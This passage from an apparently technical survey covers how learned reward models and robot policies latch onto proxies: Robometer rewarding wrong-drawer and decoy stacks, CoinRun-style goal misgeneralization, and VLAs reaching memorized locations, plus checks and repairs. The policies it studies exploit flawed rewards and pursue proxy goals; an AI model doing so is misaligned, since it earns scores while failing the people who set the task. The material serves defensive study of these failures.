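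The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% did after the researchers swapped the cubes. A decoy stack therefore takes the place of a target stack, whereas a wrong-object failure in the drawer task competes with every other attempt. Under the rule, wrong-object stacks should become more common if they score higher than target stacks.

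With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot had stacked. The prediction was that training would increase wrong-object stacks only if the decoy was in that position. The researchers fixed the prediction and the statistical test for each arrangement before training:

| Arrangement | Score, wrong-object stacks | Score, target stacks | Score, all attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks |
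|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | More | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, both decoys in turn | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. Training on the true signal removed wrong-object stacks in every arrangement. Training with Robometer also worked well in the second and third arrangements, where task success reached 88% and 84%. The same reward model can therefore be harmful or adequate depending on which of two places the target occupies.

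In the third arrangement, which is the most informative, stacks of the blue decoy got low scores, averaging 0.17 from the second position, while stacks of the near-red decoy scored higher than target stacks. If the rule applied to each colour separately, near-red mistakes should have increased. Instead, mistakes disappeared with both decoys, because the policy makes the same choice of position for both colours, and Robometer's scores, averaged over the two, were higher for the target's position.

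The table also shows that a comparison can mislead if the competing behaviours are identified incorrectly. Wrong-object stacks scored above the overall mean in all three arrangements, so the comparison that suits the drawer task would have given two false alarms here. The researchers chose the right comparison by studying how the initial policy chose its cube. Someone with a new task would have to do the same, and the answer may be less clear than with two cubes and two positions.

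### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a procedure that a developer can follow before spending anything on reinforcement learning:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

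In their experiments this took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. The researchers did something similar with the robot trials of the initial policy, where Robometer's mean score was 0.34 for successes, 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall. The reward fails the check on real images too, by a wider margin than in simulation.

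The check was right for all nine sets of training runs the researchers tested. Wrong-object failures increased in five sets and did not increase in the other four. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The nine sets started from only three initial policies, so the results are not fully independent.

Passing the check is also weaker evidence than failing it. If the initial policy never opens the wrong drawer, there is nothing to score in step 4, but the policy might still learn to do so later in training. The labels in step 2 only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of. The rule is exact only for weak optimisation, so a policy that trains for longer may exploit a few very high scores that hardly affected the mean.

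### Remedies that fail

Optimising a reward more gently when it fails the check reduces the problem, but also the benefit. From the second starting policy, success was up by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 after a quarter of the training. The increases were 3.1 and 2.0 points halfway through, and 8.4 and 3.8 at the end. There was no early stage at which only success improved. This follows from the rule, because the condition for growth is the same however weak the optimisation is.

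The χ² penalty probably has the same weakness, though Luo and colleagues did not test it. If we again treat each attempt as a single step, the policy with the highest reward at a given small χ² distance multiplies the frequency of each attempt by 1 + k(r − r̄), where r̄ is the mean reward and k is a positive number. Wrong-object failures therefore grow under the same condition as before. The penalty works well against behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, such as parking on an on-ramp. But the drawer policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, and raising that to 50% takes a χ² distance of only about 1.1, compared with 24 for a failure that starts at 1%.

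Another idea is to score each attempt twice, once with the real instruction and once with an instruction that names the upper drawer, and subtract the second score from the first. If the model distinguished between the instructions, the difference would be high only for the middle drawer. With Robometer, successes score 0.68 under the real instruction and 0.75 under the other, a difference of −0.07. Wrong-object failures score 0.62 and 0.60, a difference of +0.02. The subtraction ranks the failures above the successes because it can't recover a distinction that the model doesn't make.

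A third remedy sets the reward to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moves by more than 1 mm. But in 85 of its 88 successes, the initial policy also moved another drawer by more than that, so those successes earned no reward. After training under this rule, the policy succeeded in 25 of 512 attempts, down from 88. A looser limit would reward more successes, but somebody would have to choose it for each task.

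Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures, and used its output as the reward. From the second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points without an increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave practically the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable once the labels were available. This works well for a single task, but a general reward model is supposed to make such labels unnecessary.

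### Putting the other objects back

The repair that Luo and colleagues propose removes the part of the score that an attempt earns by moving the wrong thing. It leaves the reward model as it is and changes the images:

1. After an attempt ends, restore the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames that the reward model would see.
2. Put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it was at the start. Leave the robot and the named object as they are.
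3. Render the frames again and score them with the original instruction.

If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed, so the attempt seems to have achieved nothing. If the robot opened the middle drawer and nudged the upper one on the way, the new frames still show a success.

On the initial drawer policy's attempts, the repaired reward lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score of successes hardly changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. In the first stacking arrangement, the score for wrong-object stacks dropped from 0.67 to 0.01. The repaired reward therefore passed the check on both tasks, and training confirmed that the repair worked. In three drawer runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with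 the simulator's true signal. In three stacking runs, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

Re-rendering the frames could have changed the scores by itself, so the researchers also trained policies on re-rendered frames with every object left where it was. Wrong-object failures grew as before, to between 47 and 91 of 128 attempts in stacking, which indicates that the difference comes from putting the objects back.

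On the real robot, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer's ordinary score. Their success rates were about equal, at 18.3% and 17.5%.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore and edit past states, so a robot that learns directly in a kitchen can't use it. Image editing might one day replace the simulator, but an editing model could itself mix up the drawers. The developer also has to know which objects the task should leave alone. An instruction to fetch the cup from behind the cereal box doesn't name the box, yet the robot may have to move it, and editing the box back to its original place could produce an impossible picture.

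The repaired reward also doesn't penalise side effects. It no longer gives credit for an open upper drawer, but if opening that drawer would spill something, the designer needs a separate penalty. It also doesn't correct mistakes about the named object. The robot hand that OpenAI's judges mistook for one grasping an object would look the same after re-rendering, because the hand and the object would stay where they were.

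## Robots that learn the wrong target from correct training signals

When its reward was the simulator's true signal, the drawer policy opened the wrong drawer hardly more often than before. But a policy can pursue the wrong target even when every reward it received was correct or every demonstration it copied was flawless.

### Goal misgeneralization

A policy π trained on a correct reward R shows goal misgeneralization if four conditions hold:

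1. In training, π earns a high return under R.
2. Under new conditions, its return under R is low.
3. Its behaviour under the new conditions would earn a high return under some other reward R′, which also fitted its behaviour in training.
4. It has the skills that the intended task requires under the new conditions.

The third condition needs a limit on what counts as R′, because any behaviour earns a high return under a reward for exactly that behaviour. R′ should be a simple goal that accounts for what the policy does in many situations. For the fourth condition, Shah and colleagues propose that a system is capable of a task if it can learn to do it well with little extra training, compared with learning it from scratch.

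The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles and monsters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on automatically generated levels and rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

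The reward was correct on every level, including those with the coin in an unusual place. But on the training levels, nobody could reach the coin without reaching the end, so for every policy π,

J_train(π, R_coin) = J_train(π, R_end).

Training uses only these returns, so a reward for reaching the end would have produced the same agent. These levels pose the same identification problem as the X-rays described earlier.

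Flawless demonstrations can also leave the intended target ambiguous. If the cup is in the same spot in every recording, a person makes the same movements whether they look for the cup or remember the spot, and the recording contains only the movements.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. Randomizing 2% of the levels made the failure much less common, and larger shares reduced it further, even though the incentive to seek the coin itself was small. If an agent that always runs to the end misses half of the randomly placed coins, it loses only 1% of its reward when 2% of the levels are randomized, and nothing when none are.

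In 2023 the company Aligned AI claimed to have solved the problem, in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. Its agent received no reward information from the new levels, but the method assumed access to unlabelled experience of them. It used this experience to find candidate goals that agree on the training levels but disagree on the new ones, much as DivDis does with classifiers. The method also requires the intended goal to be among the candidates, and some way of acting well when they conflict. The claim is fair for this game at most, since a coin and the end of a level are easy to tell apart on the screen.

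### What an instruction is worth in training

Robots that take instructions can have a similar problem, because people often record demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene. If every recording that shows a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, the policy can infer the task from the image alone.

Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action. The lowest average log loss a policy can reach is H(a | v, ℓ) with the instruction and H(a | v) without it, where H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. The difference is the cost of ignoring the instruction:

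H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The second equality holds because mutual information is symmetric, and the inequality holds because the entropy of an instruction can't be negative. So if the scene nearly determines the instruction, with H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε, ignoring the instruction adds at most ε to the loss.

For example, if 95% of the demonstrations in a scene open the middle drawer and 5% open the upper one, ε is about 0.2. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, it is 2.3. Many robot policies minimise squared error instead, but a similar bound applies. For actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1, ignoring the instruction adds at most 2ε to the squared error of each component of the action. (This follows from Pinsker's inequality.)

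Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use the bound on log loss to explain why policies ignore language. They also trained a VLA without any instructions and compared it with an ordinary one. Most of their tests came from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only |
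|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| RoboCasa (24 kitchen tasks) | 47.8 | 44.7 |

In LIBERO-Goal, several tasks share one arrangement of objects, so a policy can't identify the task from the image alone. The suite has ten tasks, so a score of 9.8% is about what a policy would get by picking one at random. On the other tests, a policy can score well without understanding the instructions.

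Lian and colleagues conclude that such data prevent a model from learning to depend on the instruction. That is too strong. The bound limits what a policy gains by using the instruction, but it doesn't determine which rule a particular network learns. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLAs on the same demonstrations of two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then swapped the angles. A VLA called π0 attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of these conflict cases, while the much smaller SmolVLA never did. (SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of them, so it mostly failed in other ways.)

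Conversely, if the instruction nearly determines where the object is, a policy loses almost nothing by ignoring the object's position in the image. In LIBERO-Object, each object has one usual place in its demonstrations. Such data therefore allow a policy to take two shortcuts, ignoring the instruction or using it to recall the object's usual place.

### Six policies and a moved object

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two shortcuts in six VLAs trained on LIBERO. They used LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with altered scenes and instructions, and recorded where the robot's gripper first closed. They counted a reach if it closed on the requested object.

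In one test they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. If the gripper closes at the object's old position, the policy has learned a shortcut, but it may be either recalling where the named object stood in training or going to the scene's usual target regardless of the instruction. To distinguish these, they added a test that kept the scene unchanged but named a different object in it, one that stood away from its own training position. A policy that follows the scene should go to the usual target, and one that recalls positions should go to where the named object stood in the demonstrations for that object. Only a policy that finds the named object in the image should reach it.

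The table shows where the gripper first closed, in per cent of 100 or 200 episodes. The remaining episodes ended elsewhere:

| Policy | Object moved: old place | Object moved: the object | Other object requested: scene's usual target | Other object requested: its training place | Other object requested: the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
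| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

The first three policies respond to the scene. The three π policies respond to the instruction, but mostly by moving the arm to a memorized location. An ordinary test of instruction following could easily miss this, because a new instruction does change where the arm goes.

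### Attention on the object, arm at the old place

In these tests, only π0.5 reached a moved object, so Zhang and colleagues examined its attention weights. A VLA processes words, image patches and actions as units called tokens, and attention weights set how much information each token takes from the others. In π0.5, the tokens for an object's name gave the moved object 6.4 times as much attention as the average part of the image, compared with 1.3 times for the tokens for another object's name. In the four other policies measured, the tokens for the object's own name gave it between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

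The difference existed before the policies were trained on LIBERO. All three π policies started from the same VLM, in which attention from an object's name followed the object when it was moved. π0.5 kept this behavior through its general robot training, but π0 and π0-FAST lost it.

High attention doesn't prove that the policy uses the object's location. To test this, the researchers blocked connections inside the network while leaving the images and instructions unchanged. An instruction can affect the actions of π0.5 by two pathways:

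- **The grounding pathway.** Image tokens read the instruction, and action tokens then read the image tokens.
- **The direct pathway.** Action tokens read the instruction themselves.

They ran 200 episodes with moved objects under each condition:

| Blocked pathway | Reaches | Closed at the old place | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
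| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

This count of reaches is stricter than the one in the previous table. In two of the five tasks, the object was moved to a place where other objects had been in training, so a shortcut could also have led the arm there. The researchers excluded those reaches but still counted the completed tasks, which is why 81 exceeds 64.

With the grounding pathway blocked, the arm never reached the object, so π0.5 does use the object's location. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the number of reaches, so the same instruction also steers the arm towards the object's old place. General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, because when the test was repeated with the objects in their usual places, the arm still reached them in 213 of 250 episodes with the grounding pathway blocked and in 249 with the direct pathway blocked.

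Another experiment gave the two pathways different instructions. In a task about orange juice, the image tokens received the correct instruction while the action tokens received one for another object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed where that other object had been during training. It never did so when the action tokens received the correct instruction or none. The direct pathway from instruction to action can therefore carry a location remembered from training.

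In π0, by contrast, neither block produced any reaches by the strict count. Its name attention doesn't follow moved objects, so the blocks probably had little correct information to release.

### Correcting the arm's direction at run time

Zhang and colleagues turned the two blocks into a remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). Like the drawer policy, π0.5 starts from random numbers. It adjusts them in ten steps, each in a direction v that the network computes. PSG computes v three times at each step: normally, with the grounding pathway partly blocked, and with the direct pathway blocked. The differences give the contribution of each pathway, v_g and v_d. The robot then uses

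v + 5v_g − v_d,

which strengthens the pull towards the object and removes the pull towards the old place. This needs no training and no information about where the object is, but each decision takes about half as long again.

Across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, the reach rate rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

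The researchers chose the factor of 5 partly by using tasks and starting positions that also appear in the test. On the 280 episodes where neither the task nor the starting position was used in that choice, success still about doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%, but the gain was 14 percentage points instead of 24.

The results also varied between objects, with success rising from 0 to 82% for the milk but staying at zero for the barbecue sauce. Attention from the sauce's name is little higher on the sauce than elsewhere, so PSG has no useful signal to strengthen. On π0, PSG led to 6 reaches in 500 episodes and no completed tasks.

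### Representing a target and acting on it

When a policy goes to an object's old location, its behavior alone doesn't show why. The policy may have no usable information about where the object is now, or it may have that information but not use it. It may also, like π0.5 with the milk, use the information but still go to the old location because another influence is stronger.

Finding that a network represents the target is therefore weak evidence about what the network will do. Similarly, Mallen and colleagues found that language models could give wrong answers while their activations still contained the right ones. The π0.5 experiments add a causal test, which shows that information can affect the action without determining it.

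The distinction also affects whether these failures count as goal misgeneralization. PSG changes none of the policy's parameters, so when π0.5 picks up the moved milk and puts it in the basket, it must already have had the skills to do so, which satisfies the fourth condition. The case of π0 is less clear because it can grasp and carry, but nothing so far shows that it can find a moved object by name. Its failure would count as goal misgeneralization if a little extra training on moved objects were enough to fix it, but would be closer to incompetence if π0 had to learn the link between names and objects almost from scratch.

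Training had no reason to weaken either pathway in π0.5, because both lead the arm to the same spot in the usual scenes.

### Demonstrations that vary in the right way

Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible. This makes ε larger, and their LIBERO-Goal result shows that a policy trained on such data can't succeed without the instruction. But the objects in LIBERO-Goal still have usual places, and when LIBERO-PRO moves them, π0.5 completes only 33.2% of the tasks and OpenVLA-OFT completes none. Unless the training data also varies the objects' positions, a policy can still succeed in training by memorizing where the objects are.

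More demonstrations of the same kind help much less. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, trained π0.5 to put a named object into a named container on a real robot. Doubling the demonstrations raised success on 50 test cases from 42% to 48%. An irrelevant object near the robot's wrist camera still diverted the arm in 66% of separate trials, down from 68%. When the gripper closed on nothing, the robot still lifted it in 80% of trials, down from 82%.

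The failed grasp involves a different fault in the data. In successful demonstrations, the gripper always lifts after closing, so there is no example of the right response to an empty grasp. Somebody has to record one, because a better description of the scene can't supply it.

Liu and colleagues' method, Perturbot, changes the training data in three ways:

- It adds distracting objects to the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded action remains correct.
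- It adds detailed captions, such as which hand grasps which mug and where the mug stands.
- It adds recordings of random movements and failed attempts, cut into segments and labelled with what the robot actually did.

These changes raised success to 52%, 54% and 56% separately, and to 84% together. The distracting object diverted the arm in 20% of trials, and lifting after an empty grasp fell to 24%. Each policy ran each of the 50 cases once, so the 95% intervals are wide, about 14 points either side of the 42% and 10 points either side of the 84%.

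They also propose a score, GroundFscore, that needs no robot trials. It compares the policy's predicted actions before and after an edit to its input. Some edits should make no difference, such as an object placed out of the way. Others should change the action by a known amount, such as naming a different object. Let R be how much the action changes when it shouldn't, and S the share of the required change that the policy makes when it should. The score is

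2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that makes half of the required change, and changes by a fifth when it should stay the same, scores 0.62. A policy that ignores its input scores zero because S = 0, even though R is also 0. The zero score matters because ignoring an input can look like robustness. When the researchers removed the wrist camera, the distracting object diverted the arm in only 12% of trials, but task success fell to 26%.

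Across 36 trained policies, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding these failures in robot trials, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. The policies came from the same experiments as the Perturbot results, and many differed in exactly the training changes the score is meant to detect, so its value for other policies is less certain. The score also requires an expert to record the correct action for each edit that should change the robot's action.

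### Getting more from the same demonstrations

Two other remedies keep the existing demonstrations and change how the policy learns from them.

LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, tries to reward actions that reveal which instruction the robot received. It adds 64 trainable tokens to the vision-language model, and only these tokens pass information to the part that produces actions. The tokens come before the instruction in one branch of training, where they can read only the image, and after it in the other, where they can read the image and the instruction. On SimplerEnv, a simulated test that looks quite different from the real-world training videos, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, with the added tokens alone accounting for about 2 points of the gain. With real vegetables, the robot succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy.

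The reason for LangForce's gain is not fully clear. The derivation calls for a measure of how much information the action gives about the instruction beyond what the image gives. The loss in the paper instead uses tokens that have access only to the image, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The extra loss may help mainly by preserving the VLM's language ability. When asked a mathematical question, the ordinary policy produced gibberish, while the LangForce version could still answer. The main experiments don't include a test with moved objects or swapped requests, which would show more directly whether LangForce removes the shortcuts.

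Gerigk and colleagues tried to make the visual cue harder to use. Their method, task scrubbing, is a form of the adversarial training described earlier, in which the extra classifier tries to identify the task from the image features. These are the results on the swapped camera angles, in per cent:

| Policy | Success | Followed the camera angle | Success with the usual angles |
|---|---|---|---|
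| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

The averages for π0.5 combine three training runs with different results. In two, the model stopped following the camera angle, but in the third it still followed it in about 90% of cases. On a real robot, where cup colour and background both indicated the task, scrubbing raised one small model's success from 0 to 100% in cases where the two cues conflicted, though this was a single training run.

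The name "scrubbing" is slightly misleading, because a simple classifier could still identify the task from the image features after training. The researchers think the features kept changing during training, which made the instruction a more stable cue. The method needs a task label for each demonstration, which is usually easy to supply, but they have tested it only with two tasks at a time. They also chose the method's strength partly by success on conflict cases, so a developer without such cases would have to guess what strength to use.

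### A remedy for one shortcut can feed the other

Making a policy rely more on its instruction helps if it was following the scene instead, but can do harm if the instruction already sends the arm to a remembered place. Zhang and colleagues tested CAG, an earlier form of run-time guidance that strengthens the instruction's whole effect without separating the pathways. With CAG, the arm reached the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21, and most of the misses ended at the soup's old place. APT, a method that changes training, did better than π0.5 when the request changed but worse when the objects moved.

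LangForce and scrubbing might have the same side effect, since both are meant to make a policy rely more on language. Neither was tested for it. A developer should therefore find out which shortcut a policy uses before choosing a remedy.

| Remedy | What it needs | Test | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the demonstrations | 500 more recordings | Real pick-and-place | 42 → 48 |
| Perturbot | Edited images, captions, random and failed movements | Real pick-and-place | 42 → 84 |
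| LangForce | Retraining on the same data | SimplerEnv | 55.2 → 66.5 |
| Task scrubbing (π0) | Task labels and retraining | Swapped camera angles | 0 → 48 |
| PSG (π0.5) | More computation at run time | Moved objects | 16.6 → 40.8 |

Only the first two rows come from the same test, so the table can't be used to rank the others. PSG is the easiest to try, but it can only strengthen what the policy has already learned. RSS, a trained alternative that Zhang and colleagues also tested, completed 54.8% of the tasks with moved objects.

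### Are the benchmarks too narrow?

A sceptic could say that the training data caused these failures. In LIBERO-Object, each object appears in one place, so a policy that returns to that place has learned exactly what the demonstrations showed. Policies trained on varied data might not fail this way, and nobody would deploy one trained only on LIBERO.

Some of the evidence supports this. In the swap test on five LIBERO-Object tasks, π0.5, which had more varied robot training, was the only one of the six models to reach a moved object. Models also fail less often when the target moves only a short distance. In a LIBERO-Goal test, π0.5 reached every target moved by less than 20 cm, while π0-FAST reached 80% and π0 42.5%. Of the targets moved by more than 30 cm, π0.5 reached only 24%, π0-FAST 3% and π0 none. Lian and colleagues found that on large collections of real robot videos, training without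 instructions raised the action loss from 0.08 to 0.13. This is an increase of over 60%, although they call the values comparable, so instructions do help models predict actions in varied data.

Extreme tests can also exaggerate the problem. In the LIBERO-PRO version of "open the middle drawer" with moved objects, none of the ten methods that Zhang and colleagues compared touched the middle drawer first in any of 50 episodes. Because even the methods designed to correct the problem scored zero, the test provides little evidence of how the methods differ.

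But the failures also occur outside LIBERO. Liu and colleagues drew the objects for each real scene from a pool of 100 items, so the same combination rarely appeared twice, yet the ordinary policy still followed the distracting object in two thirds of trials. Within LIBERO, policies failed even when no other object stood in the target's old place, as in the test that moved targets by measured distances.

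The objection is correct that the failure rates come from particular training data and don't generalize to all robots. The ε bound implies the same, since it depends on how strongly scenes and instructions are correlated in the recordings. But narrow data are common in practice. Someone who adapts a general policy to one kitchen may well record a few dozen demonstrations with the cup in its usual spot, even though moving it between recordings would take very little effort.

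## Evaluation criteria that tell target from proxy

A criterion is suitable for checking whether a remedy worked only if a system that follows the proxy scores clearly worse on it than one that follows the target. Accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution often fails this requirement, and it can even rank the proxy-following system higher.

Suppose one system looks for collapsed lungs and judges the lung correctly in a share a of images. Another looks for chest tubes and judges the tube correctly in a share b. Let q be the share of conflict cases. If each system's errors are spread evenly, the lung detector's accuracy is a and the tube detector's is

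b(1 − q) + (1 − b)q,

because in a conflict case the tube detector gets the right answer only by misjudging the tube. Tubes are easier to see than lung edges, so take a = 90%, b = 98% and q = 5%. The tube detector then scores 93.2% and the lung detector 90%. A developer who keeps the more accurate system keeps the tube detector, and a larger sample only makes the developer surer of the choice. On the conflict cases alone, the lung detector still scores 90% and the tube detector 2%.

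### What an overall AUROC can hide

Reward models have the same problem. On the 512 attempts of the first drawer policy before reinforcement learning, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. Luo and colleagues break this figure into its parts. As with the X-rays with and without tubes, the overall value is a weighted average over subgroups, here subgroups of failures:

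A = λ A_W + (1 − λ) A_N,

where A_W compares successes with wrong-object failures, A_N compares them with other failures, and λ is the share of wrong-object failures among all failures.

There were 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ is 72/424, or about 0.17. Robometer reached 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539, barely better than chance, against wrong-object failures:

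0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

The overall value would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had ranked them all correctly. So a developer who sees 0.85 can't tell from that number how the reward model treats the failures that matter most.

The overall AUROC also changes with the mix of failures. After training on Robometer, about a third of the remaining failures were on the wrong object. If A_W and A_N stayed the same, this mix would lower the overall AUROC to about 0.79 with no change in the reward model.

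In the experiments from the second starting policy, Luo and colleagues pooled 20,992 attempts by the initial and trained policies. The overall AUROC was 0.813, but A_W was 0.372, so Robometer usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures. The top of the ranking is worth examining separately because strong optimisation favours the highest scores.

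### Does offline accuracy predict the result of training?

Offline accuracy is a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts, before any policy trains on its scores. In an early simulation experiment, Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward, found that offline accuracy predicted well how the trained policies would perform. They took a VLM and several checkpoints of a reward model trained from it, measured each one's average error on held-out attempts, and used each to train policies on three simulated tasks. Lower error correlated with better policies, at 0.83.

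In Luo and colleagues' runs with 24 fixed sets of starting noise, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, measured before training on Robometer, had a correlation of only 0.10 with the later increase in wrong-object failures. Their own check uses the mean score of wrong-object failures minus the mean score of all attempts, which had a correlation of 0.80 with that increase.

That comparison rests on only five training runs. The approximate 95% interval is about −0.3 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.80, and about −0.9 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.10. Wrong-object failures also rose by 47 to 75 percentage points in all five runs, so the correlations only reflect differences among large increases. The nine correct predictions described earlier are much stronger evidence for the check.

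The two findings are compatible even when taken at face value. Lee and colleagues compared better and worse reward models, and a model that can't recognise progress gives a policy little to learn from. Luo and colleagues kept one fairly accurate model and measured how much a particular failure grew. Lee and colleagues also used a different outcome, how well the policy did its task. By that standard the main Robometer runs on the drawer task went well, because success rose along with wrong-object failures. A reward model could therefore fit the RoboReward trend perfectly and still make a policy open the wrong drawer more often.

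A correlation also doesn't guarantee that a policy optimised against the reward model will do the task. Luo and colleagues cite Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, for the point that low prediction error need not mean low regret after optimisation. Regret is the amount of true reward a policy misses compared with the best possible policy. For example, suppose a reward model scores 999 of 1,000 recorded attempts correctly but gives the last one, a failure, a slightly higher score than any success. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error is about 0.001, but a policy that discovers this failure and repeats it gets the highest possible score without ever completing the task.

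Developers can reasonably use offline accuracy to discard poor reward models, but it is a bad reason to trust the one that remains. Before training a policy with that model, they should also test the model on the policy's own attempts.

### How many conflict cases a test needs

The direct remedy is to report accuracy separately on conflict cases, where the target and the proxy imply different answers. Worst-group accuracy does this when someone has labelled the proxy. For a robot policy, conflict cases include scenes in which the requested object has moved. Such cases are rare, however, and a percentage based on a handful of them is unreliable.

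If a system gets about half of n independent cases right, the 95% interval around its accuracy extends roughly h = 0.98/√n on either side, so a chosen h requires about 0.96/h² cases. The last column assumes that 5% of incoming images are conflict cases:

| 95% interval | Conflict cases needed | Images to collect at random |
|---|---|---|
| ± 20 points | 24 | 480 |
| ± 10 points | 96 | 1,900 |
| ± 5 points | 384 | 7,700 |
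| ± 3 points | 1,067 | 21,300 |

Searching for conflict cases takes less effort than waiting for them. Estimating accuracy requires fewer cases when it is near 0% or 100%, but a perfect score on a small test is easy to overrate. A system that makes no mistakes on 30 conflict cases could still have an error rate of nearly 10%.

Comparing two systems on separate cases takes about twice as many cases for each. In an early study by Luo and colleagues with 40 robot trials per policy, training on Robometer raised wrong-object failures by 15.0 percentage points, but the interval ran from −5.0 to 33.5, so the increase might have been chance. Their later study, from the other starting policy, used 120 trials per condition and found an almost identical increase of 15.8 points, with an interval from 6.6 to 25.8.

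Cases also have to be independent. Ten X-rays of one patient provide less information than single X-rays of ten patients. The number of training runs also matters when studying how a reward affects policies in general, because a thousand attempts by one trained policy give a precise estimate for that policy only.

### Recording what actually happened

The drawer experiments showed why wrong-object failures should be counted separately from other failures. But this count misses attempts in which the robot opens both drawers, because those count as successes. Across the eight Robometer runs, about half of the gain in success came from attempts in which the robot also opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm, compared with only about a quarter under the simulator's true signal.

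The evaluator also has to choose the threshold, here 20 mm. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with thresholds from 5 to 50 mm, and Robometer still produced 8 to 11 points more wrong-object failures than the true signal. A result that held at only one threshold would deserve much less trust.

The outcome must also be measured independently of the reward. The five main Robometer runs raised the mean Robometer score about twice as much as the runs that used the true signal (0.137 compared with 0.062), but they raised success by less.

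A proxy can rank policies in the opposite order from their true success rates. In four stacking experiments with the blue decoy, Luo and colleagues used LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. The initial policies succeeded in 81 of 256 attempts. Training on the true signal raised the number of successes to 226 while the LIV score fell, and training on LIV reduced it to 16 while the LIV score rose.

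On the real robot, the researchers defined outcomes by how many centimetres each drawer had opened. People can also judge outcomes from video, but a judge who sees only the reward model's camera view may miss the same things the model does, as OpenAI's judges did when the gripper hid the object.

### Hiding the target

A different kind of test removes the target from the image. If performance stays high, the system must be using something else.

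In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection to train and test networks on full images, images with the lungs blacked out, and images with everything except the lungs blacked out. Each mask followed either the outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them. For fluid around the lungs, all five kinds of network reached AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.93 when the test images had the same mask as the training images. For pneumonia, the network trained with the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out still reached 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so these facts alone don't account for the results.

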